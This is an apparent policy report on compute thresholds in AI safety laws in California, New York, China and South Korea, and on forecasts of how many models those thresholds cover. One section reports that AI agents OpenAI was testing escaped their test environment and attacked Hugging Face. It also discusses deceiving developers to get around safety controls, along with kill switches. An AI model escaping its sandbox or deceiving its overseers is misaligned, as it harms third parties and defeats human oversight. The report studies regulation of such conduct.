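Because the three states share one definition, an analyst who has worked out a company's status in California has very probably worked it out for the other two. To get that uniformity, New York gave up its rule on distilled models. Under the original New York bill, a developer could have been covered after spending $6 million on distilling a frontier model. Now the law covers that developer only if its own training run exceeds 10^26 operations, which costs about twenty times as much.

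CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those that share California's core priorities, but Michigan's has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Epoch AI's compute figures would be useful there only indirectly, for estimating what a model cost.

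New York's register will be an official inventory of companies. Large frontier developers must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that identifies the company and its owners, which California has never asked companies to do. But as under California's SB 53, each company first decides for itself whether the law covers it. A developer with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations won't be in the register because its revenue is too low.

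Comparing Epoch AI's database with the New York register could still reveal errors or omissions in either, to the extent that the office makes the names public. If a company registers but Epoch AI lists none of its models above 10^26, either an estimate is too low or the company has a large model that it has not announced. If a company earns billions and Epoch AI puts one of its models at 3 × 10^26, but the company has not registered, the office would have a reason to write to it. Neither comparison is possible in California.

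An Illinois auditor could in principle examine a company's training records. But only companies that already accept that the law covers them will hire an auditor, and they are the least likely to be hiding their compute.

California will register AI auditors, whereas New York's list will cover developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Together they create a compulsory register of AI auditors, originally due to start in 2029, and a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but an audit can reduce a developer's liability if its system causes harm.

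### The yearly review of SB 53's definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature each year whether and how to update the three definitions. The department must consider technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the official entry for its *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

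An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the department's report, according to the California Assembly. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department could at least raise the federal one. In California, the department's recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes a bill.

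In comments on a draft of California's 2025 expert report, the Institute for Law & AI identified three obstacles to updating such definitions. Companies fear large or unpredictable changes, some people worry that an agency with broad discretion will extend its own reach, and state agencies may lack staff or knowledge. California's arrangement addresses the first two by leaving the decision to the legislature, but it does little about the third. The department has to judge whether the 10^26 threshold still covers the right companies, and the Act gives it no compute figures, so it will almost certainly have to rely on outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's.

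The process will also be slow. If the department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the change would by default take effect in January 2028. At Epoch AI's long-run growth rate, the largest training runs would then be 4.4 times as big as they were a year earlier.

The Center for Data Innovation would rather have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would cover small models that are dangerous, but, as with the federal cyber test, developers could not calculate their status before training.

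In November 2026 a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, along with how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. It describes the law chiefly as a way of producing evidence, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and the state checking them.

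On that view, the scope of the law also determines what the state can learn. A developer just below 10^26 publishes no framework and reports no incidents, so officials deciding whether to lower the threshold have no evidence from the companies that a lower threshold would add. This favours setting the threshold somewhat too low at first, at least while the duties consist mostly of disclosure. Compulsory audits would weaken the argument, because each additional company would then cost more. (Two members of the writing group have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the answer, one to Anthropic and one to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.)

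### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the model repository Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the original bill, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original.

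It would be natural to assume that "threshold" here means 10^26 operations. The definition of a critical safety incident is a much better explanation. In the National Law Review's summary, a reportable incident is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
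- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less damage than that. Only deception requires no injury or damage, and the state evidently did not think it applied.

If California had set the compute threshold at 10^25, or even 10^23, an escape that hurt nobody would still not have been a reportable loss of control. If it had kept the threshold at 10^26 but dropped the injury requirement, OpenAI would have had to report the attack, provided that the agents ran on a frontier model, which outsiders cannot confirm. Nothing in the state's response suggests that it also had a compute-based reason for treating the attack as outside the law, though it could have had one. Its later proposals mainly concern the definition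 of an incident.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, and how to require outside evaluators and an emergency "kill switch". The bill he vetoed had included a kill switch requirement.

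### The November 2026 recommendations

The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its main proposals are state safety standards, continuing oversight by independent evaluators, and a power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident. The article's detailed list of the recommendations includes no change to the 10^26 threshold.

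Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that it would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. This would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed and leave the compute test unchanged.

Accounts of the plan differ on which companies the new standards would bind. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's office promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. Wiblin's version is more plausible, since most companies that build AI models could not afford independent testing at every stage of development, and the office presents the plan as an extension of the existing framework. If Wiblin is right, the definitions in SB 53 will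 matter much more than they do now. A company that wrongly concludes the law doesn't cover it currently fails to publish some documents, but under the plan it would also escape compulsory testing and the state's shutdown power.

The plan also uses compute as a legal measure in a new way. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research so that companies can't just relabel the work.

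Nobody could use Epoch AI's database to check such a report, because a released model doesn't show what share of a company's chips was running AI researchers in a given quarter. The state would depend on the company's records and on evaluators with access to them.

None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it on incident reporting and shutdown authority. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. According to Wiblin, an urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it but needs two-thirds of both houses, while a bill from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks, so a company can be sued over an incident that SB 53 did not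 require it to report.

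## China and South Korea: a public filing list and a compute threshold

China requires companies to file with a regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public, whereas California lets companies decide privately whether its law covers them. Since April 2024, China has published a list of the services that passed. The list omits training compute because the duty to file depends on who can use a service, not on the size of the model behind it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adopted the American figure of 10^26 as its compute threshold.

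### Which services have to file

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures), its rules for generative AI, jointly with six other government bodies in July 2023. Article 2 limits the rules to services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there are exempt.

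Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Measures don't define these terms. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the duty applies to every public-facing AI service, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users, wherever the developer is based. A public chatbot therefore has to be filed even if its model was trained with only 10^22 FLOP, but a company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP doesn't have to file if it uses the model only in its own laboratory.

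The Measures require generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, so the regulator has more reason to care about how many people a model reaches than how large the model is.

### What providers submit, and what officials test

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. A company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that officials can try the model before release. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. The regulator has not published its tests, but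 the lawyers agreed that they mainly concern content.

According to Pi and colleagues, filings must now in practice meet a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025). The standard has chapters on training data, model security and safety measures, but none on model size or compute.

Article 19 of the Measures lets officials ask a provider for the source, type and amount of its training data and for an explanation of how its algorithm works. With the amount of data and the number of parameters, they could use the short formula to estimate the training compute of any filed language model. Outsiders would not see the estimate, because the same article requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

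Scholars disagree about whether China's filing process amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers had seen many companies merely register their security assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who found that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence favours Sheehan. A company can't launch a service that officials keep sending back, and Pi and colleagues add that some app stores now require a registration number before they list an app. For the services it covers, the Chinese list is therefore probably more complete than a register that relies on companies to come forward.

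### What the regulator publishes

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter procedure, registration with a local office, for products that call an already filed model. These applications must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

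Earlier totals come from Bit Wise, Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026):

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
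| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, the number of filed services rose by two thirds and the number of applications more than doubled. This growth is in products, and as ABC Color points out, the totals don't equal the number of models or companies in China. Recent additions include phone assistants from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, which etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) lists by product name.

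China also has an older and much larger register of algorithms, which is easily confused with the national filing list. It began with recommendation systems in 2022. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the register in November 2025, nearly 88% of them for generative AI. A chatbot provider typically registers its algorithm there first, which is largely a formality, and then goes through the tests for the national filing.

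The public can see each algorithm's name, category and purpose, the organisation, the product and a filing number. The regulator releases these details in batches, as Word documents, with no way to search them. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* had to combine all the records into a single spreadsheet before analysing them, but describes the effort as worthwhile because no comparable list exists for the United States.

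The number of entries can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI development. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, so companies there have a reason to register two algorithms when one might be enough. Local governments also compete on the totals. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) claims that the city accounts for 30% of the country's filed models.

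The rules also leave gaps in the list. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so a model still in testing doesn't appear, even after a year. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had registered. Bit Wise notes that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public. Bit Wise also expected some companies to launch abroad while they waited for approval at home, so a model could be available abroad but missing from the Chinese list, at least for a time.

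### DeepSeek in two inventories

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, had two entries in the algorithm register by November 2025. The first dates from June 2024, seven months before R1, so it must have been for an earlier product. According to Xinhua, DeepSeek had also completed the national filing by March 2025. These entries show that DeepSeek is allowed to serve the Chinese public, and roughly since when.

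Epoch AI's database lists models, so its researchers had to decide whether to count R1 separately from V3, the model it was built on. The Chinese entries don't show that the two are related, or that DeepSeek's reported training compute is below the European threshold, which an EU official would want to know first.

Counting entries would be a poor way to rank developers, because companies with many products have many entries. Baidu filed its Ernie model twice, once for the consumer app and website and once for business customers. Tencent has 33 entries in the algorithm register, ByteDance 23 and SenseTime 16. By that measure DeepSeek would be a minor company, close to the 76% of organisations that have registered a single algorithm.

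The Chinese lists are more useful as a source of leads. 36kr estimated that developers had registered about 137 models by May 2024. A month earlier, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed only 19 Chinese models above 10^23 FLOP. Most of the others were probably smaller, but a few may have been large models that had received no press coverage. The lists would give a researcher the names and developers of these models, but the researcher would have to find their size and training data elsewhere.

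### South Korea's threshold of 10^26

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. An AI system is "high-performance" if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), which cites the Ministry of Science and ICT's notice of the draft decree. The ministry used the word "cumulative", which suggests post-training counts as well as the original run.

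The final decree, signed the day before it took effect, omits some provisions that the ministry had announced during drafting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. It very probably kept the compute threshold. In late December, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted, and Cooley still gave the threshold as 10^26 five days after the law took effect.

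High-performance systems are subject to the safety duties in Article 32 of the Act. A separate category, "high-impact" AI, covers systems used in ten sensitive sectors, whatever their training compute. Companies that operate those systems must, among other things, explain the systems' results and allow for human intervention. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a single system can belong to both categories and be subject to both sets of duties.

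Korean officials called the safety duties for the most advanced AI a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). That is true only if one counts only countries, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 had been in force for three weeks.

The threshold itself follows an American national security memorandum, Asia Business Daily reported while the decree was still a draft. It is ten times the European one. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* treats the high number as part of a deliberate effort to apply the law to as few companies as possible. (The article also wrongly gives the threshold in operations "per second".)

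At the draft stage, the ministry said no model, Korean or foreign, met the threshold, though it expected some to soon. That conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. The ministry may have counted only figures that developers had confirmed, or considered other criteria besides compute. If it requires confirmed figures, a developer can stay out of the category by not disclosing its training compute. The ministry does not appear to have named a qualifying model since.

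The developer presumably has to calculate the total, because only the developer has the training records. But IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act gives little detail about which company in the supply chain has each duty, and leaves much of this to the decree and the ministry's guidelines. A Korean firm that builds a product on a foreign model would usually be unable to calculate the total. The ministry also promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines, so for now a developer risks little by not disclosing its total.

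### Proposals for compulsory national registries

China's official list of models has no compute figures. Epoch AI's database includes them, but Epoch AI has no legal power to demand them. A compulsory national registry could be official and include compute figures. The legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for one in 2023. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, sets out a longer version of the proposal, with Hadfield as a co-author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators.

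Under their proposal, a developer would register a frontier model with the government before releasing it, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would include the compute used in training, retraining and post-training, along with the number of parameters, the amount and origin of the training data, general information about the hardware, and the results of any safety tests. An official could then check the declared compute against the short formula. An outsider could not do this with the Chinese list or Europe's planned list of names.

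McKernon and colleagues point to the EU's chemicals law, REACH, as a precedent for the proposal. It requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The threshold is the same for harmless and toxic substances, so it is a crude filter, as a compute threshold is.

McKernon and colleagues answer the objection that a registry would cost too much by proposing that it ask mainly for information the developer already has, and that a developer with a family of similar models maintain entries only for the most capable ones. They would also set the threshold above every model released by September 2024, which would exempt small developers at first. Filling in such a form is a trivial expense for a company spending $130 million on chips for one training run. The government's costs could be harder to control. One lawyer Bit Wise interviewed said that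 the Chinese regulator was struggling to keep up with filings when there were fewer than 200 on the list, though most of that work was testing, which the proposed registry would not require.

A registry might also turn into a licensing system. McKernon and colleagues rule out licences and mandatory standards, but China's experience gives some reason to worry. When China introduced its algorithm register in 2022, companies had to file within ten working days after launching a service. Once generative AI arrived, officials began testing models before launch and delaying those they disliked, under rules whose wording had barely changed. A legislature that wanted only a registry would be wise to state in the law that a developer may release its model as soon as it has filed.

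Developers would also worry about trade secrets, since the amount of training data and the compute used for post-training are among the facts they guard most closely. The proposal would keep the registry "pragmatically confidential" and limit architecture disclosures to a high-level description. That is reasonable for developers, but if the compute figures are confidential, researchers and journalists still have to rely on outside estimates, and nobody outside the government can notice that a model is missing from the registry.

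Confidentiality also depends on security. A single database describing every frontier model, including how each company protects its weights, would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run the registry themselves, with minimal outsourcing, which limits the number of people with access. They don't propose collecting the weights, so a thief would learn about the models but couldn't run them. Leaking the descriptions of security measures would do the most damage, and regulators could leave them out and still use the registry to check compute just as well.

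McKernon and colleagues propose enforcing registration through fines set as a percentage of annual turnover and by requiring companies that use a frontier model to verify that it is registered. Customers would then help expose unregistered models, much as Chinese applications have to display the number of the model they use. By contrast, Britain has required central government departments to register the algorithms they use since 2024, but Pi and colleagues found that departments face no formal consequences for failing to do so. Even strict enforcement would not cover models that developers keep for their own use, because the duty to register would begin only with public release.

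## Forecasting how many models a threshold will cover

In the spring of 2025, two groups of researchers used Epoch AI's database to forecast how many models would exceed the legal compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A month later, Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The public record is well behind the second forecast, since Epoch AI's list of large models and its latest summary together include only three models estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP.

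Regulators need such forecasts because they have to hire staff before the models arrive. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that expects too few models may lack the capacity to enforce its own rules, or may burden far more developers than it meant to. With the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommended, the EU's AI Office would have about 1.5 supervisors per model if there were 103 models, but about 0.5 if there were 306. A forecast also shows legislators roughly when a fixed threshold will no longer cover only the most advanced models, so they can start amending it in time.

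### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A hypothetical industry that releases 15 models every year illustrates how this growth affects a fixed threshold. Each year, one model is trained with the most compute, two with a fifth of that amount, four with a twenty-fifth and eight with a hundred-and-twenty-fifth. The largest training run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year and grows fivefold each year after that.

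| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of 10 of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 × 10^27 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^27 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 15 | 26 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 15 | 41 | 3 |

The number of models released each year does not increase, yet the total above 10^26 FLOP rises from 1 to 41. By the fourth year even the smallest models exceed the threshold, so the count then depends on how many models the industry releases, not on the size of the largest one.

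The last column is for a frontier-relative threshold, which is set by its distance from the largest known training run. This threshold rises as the largest run grows, so it covers three new models every year.

### Kumar and Manning: dividing up the world's compute

Kumar and Manning start by projecting the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and take the share that goes to training. They divide this training compute among models grouped by size relative to the largest training run, using the pattern they found in Epoch AI's data on notable models. They then divide each group's compute by the compute per model to get the number of models. For example, if 6 × 10^26 FLOP goes to models of about 10^26 FLOP each, there are about six of them. Finally, they count the models above each threshold from 10^25 to 10^29 FLOP for every year to 2028.

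| Threshold | Models covered (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run so far, each year | 6–35 |

The total would pass the low end of the first range even if releases did not speed up. Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would be about 117 by the end of 2028. Reaching the high end, 306, would take six or seven new models a month.

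In the median forecast, the number of models covered by the frontier-relative threshold stays between 14 and 16 a year. It is steady partly because the method assumes that developers will keep dividing total compute among models in the same proportions. If total compute grows fourfold under that assumption, every model uses four times as much, and the number of models close to the largest doesn't change. The forecast would fail if the proportions changed, for instance if one company put most of the world's training compute into a single run.

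The share of compute that goes to training is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that developers use most of their research compute for experiments and other work besides the final training run. A forecaster who assigned all of that compute to released models would count too many models.

Kumar and Manning also caution that their estimates may be too low and don't translate directly into the number of models a law covers. For example, the AI Diffusion Framework exempted open-weight models, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

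### Epoch AI: projecting the largest run

Epoch AI's projection begins at the top, with the largest training run of each year. Three of its six inputs determine that run's size: what the developer spends on hardware, how much computing speed a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI's starting values for 2025 show how they combine. It assumes about $3 billion of hardware and a run of 100 days. An H100 chip costs $24,000 to $48,000 including its share of servers and networking, so at $34,000 each, $3 billion buys about 88,000 chips. At half their peak 16-bit speed:

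88,000 × 495 trillion × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, released that February, is 4.6 × 10^26.

The other three inputs are used to estimate the compute of the models below the largest. Epoch AI projects how many notable models developers will release each year and how many will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It bases the general distribution of training compute on models from 2010 to 2024. It then randomly samples the projected number of models from that distribution and counts how many exceed each threshold.

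In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative one, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
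| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe because it would require about 700 gigawatts for training by 2030, while most projections that Epoch AI consulted put the total power available for AI at around 100. The median scenario would require about 50 gigawatts. Epoch AI had already halved the cost of the aggressive scenario's largest cluster, from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, after an earlier version required even more power. It calls the revised scenario plausible but unlikely.

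Epoch AI also warns that its projections are too low for thresholds far below the frontier. They count only notable models, and a model of ordinary size is less likely to attract citations or set records. When a threshold is between 1/100 and 1/1,000 of the compute used in the largest training run, the true number of models above it could be four or more times the projection. The European threshold is now about 1/50 of the largest known run. If someone trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold will be 1/1,000 of the largest run, and if the forecast is 100 notable models, the total could be 400.

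### Why two forecasts from the same data differ

Epoch AI's median projection is about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP for 2028 and 235 for 2030, which suggests probably around 140 to 155 by the start of 2029. That is around the top of Kumar and Manning's range of 45 to 148 for the same date.

The two forecasts differ mainly in their starting assumptions. Kumar and Manning assume that the supply of compute limits the number of models, so a larger top run leaves less compute for the others. Epoch AI assumes that the number of notable models will continue its trend of 18% growth a year, and only afterwards checks whether there would be enough power to train them all. In Epoch AI's forecast, the largest run also grows faster, at 4.6-fold a year, than total compute does in Kumar and Manning's.

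The forecasts also disagree about how many models are near the frontier. Epoch AI forecasts 11 in 2030, which, at its growth rate of 11% a year, implies six or seven in 2025. Kumar and Manning's median is more than double that. Epoch AI nevertheless forecasts more models above 10^26, probably because it expects the frontier to grow faster and move further past that threshold.

It is unclear from the data which pattern is right, because the spread of model sizes varied a lot from year to year. Epoch AI found that using one year's pattern instead of another's could change its projections by up to a factor of two. A regulator would do better to plan for the combined range of the two forecasts than to pick one.

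### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes two with estimates above 10^26: Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative. Epoch AI's summary of its findings from September 2026 adds xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which was still the largest known training run. That makes three models above 10^26, compared with a forecast of about 10 for the start of 2026 and 30 for the start of 2027.

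Some of the gap comes from missing information. The list stops in mid-2025, and eight of its models have no compute figure. All eight would have to be above 10^26 to bring the total to 11 and make the first forecast about right, which is very unlikely. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and o3, may have been built on GPT-4o, which is estimated at 3.8 × 10^25. Three others are video models that Epoch AI considers likely, but not certain, to have passed even 10^25.

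Outsiders can also overestimate a model's training compute. Willison (2025) quotes a correction by the writer Ethan Mollick. Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI now estimates its training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It emerged in 2026 that newer Claude models had also used less compute than outsiders had assumed.

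There is good evidence that developers actually carried out fewer very large runs than the trend implied. According to Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because post-training brought greater gains for the same compute. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, so by these estimates neither model reached 10^26.

Chips were also in short supply. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You expected no new pre-training run of that size until 2027. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold each year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it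 would have been over 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

Chip sales suggest that the forecasts' growth rates were too high. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales, since a developer can devote more of its chips to one run or let the run go on longer. But over four years, growth of 4.1-fold a year multiplies compute by about 280, while growth of 2.5-fold multiplies it by only 39. If training compute grows only as fast as chip sales, Kumar and Manning's total for 2028 is about seven times too high.

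The shortfall for 2025 is probably mostly real, but it isn't unusually large for this method. When Epoch AI tested its model on past data, its two-year-ahead projections of the number of new models in a year were off by five on average, and the shortfall at the start of 2026 is about seven. For 2026, nobody outside the companies can say how far off the forecast is, because there is no current list to compare it with.

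The frontier-relative forecast has held up better so far. In the first half of 2025, developers released four models that Epoch AI estimates used at least a tenth of Grok-3's compute, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and five more for which it has no figure. Adding Grok 4, released in July, brings the total to between 5 and 10, which is compatible with Kumar and Manning's range of 6 to 35 for the full year. This is a weak test because the count covers only about half the year, and their median of 14 to 16 may still be too high.

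### Keep the threshold, raise it or tie it to the frontier

Legislators can keep the current threshold and accept that it will cover more models. The best reason to do so is that better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates of this gain ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. After three years, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one that needed between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. If models trained with 10^25 FLOP were worth examining at the start, the more capable ones trained with the same compute three years later would be too.

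But keeping the threshold requires the most complete inventory, because each year a larger share of the covered models comes from lesser-known developers, whose models public databases miss most often. The regulator would have to pay for a much wider search or rely on companies to report their own models.

Raising the threshold shortens the list of covered models only for a while, so regulators would have to keep raising it. In Epoch AI's median projection, the number of models above 10^27 FLOP lags the number above 10^26 by about a year and still passes 100 by 2030. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order covered only models larger than any yet built, and left open whether the government would update it as models grew. Trump revoked the order before the threshold was updated. The state laws that copied the threshold still use it, and the largest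 known training run now uses about five times that much compute.

To choose a new threshold, officials need accurate compute estimates for the models between the old threshold and the new one. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 23 have estimates below 10^26, two have estimates above it and eight have no estimate. If the Commission considered raising its threshold to 10^26, it would have to ask the developers about those eight, and probably about GPT-4.5 as well, since an error of a factor of two would put that model on the other side of the threshold.

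Under a frontier-relative rule, regulators don't have to find the hundreds of smaller models, and their workload stays fairly stable even if growth slows down, as it apparently has. But they do have to know how much compute the largest training run used. If that run is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a rule that covers every model within a factor of 10 of the largest has a threshold of 5 × 10^25. If a company has secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold should be 3 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 should not be covered. Even without secret models, an estimate for Grok 4 that is accurate only to within a factor of 3 could put the threshold anywhere between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. The exemption in the Diffusion Framework had the same weakness, since it depended on identifying the most powerful open-weight model.

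Developers would find such a rule hard to plan around, because a competitor's announcement could suddenly change whether the rule covers them. A rule based on rank, like Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model, would be worse, because a company choosing its compute budget can't know how many larger models its competitors will release first.

A model also doesn't become safer when someone else trains a bigger one. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a rule that covers models within a factor of 10 of the largest run would stop covering today's largest model after about 17 months. Legislators could avoid this by fixing a model's status on the day of its release. They could also have the regulator publish a fixed number as the threshold once a year, set at a tenth of the largest run it has confirmed. Developers would then know the threshold before they start training. A secret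 run would leave the threshold too low, so the regulator would examine some models unnecessarily rather than miss models it should examine. The Commission, which can demand compute figures from companies, could confirm the largest run among the models it supervises. California's Department of Technology, which has no such figures, would have to take the number from a public database.

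## Closed models whose training compute must be guessed: GPT-5 and the 2026 Claude models

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it published the number of parameters and training tokens, so anyone could calculate the training compute with the short formula. For GPT-4, three years later, it published neither. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, and the public knows about those mainly through a leak. According to Transformer, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days and assuming 33% utilisation:

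25,000 × 312 trillion × 8.2 million seconds × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure in the database. Epoch AI had even less information about GPT-5, released in August 2025, and argued only that it used less training compute than its predecessor.

Anthropic has also disclosed little. Epoch AI used the company's remark about the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that covers almost the whole gap between the European and American thresholds.

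### How Epoch AI ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5

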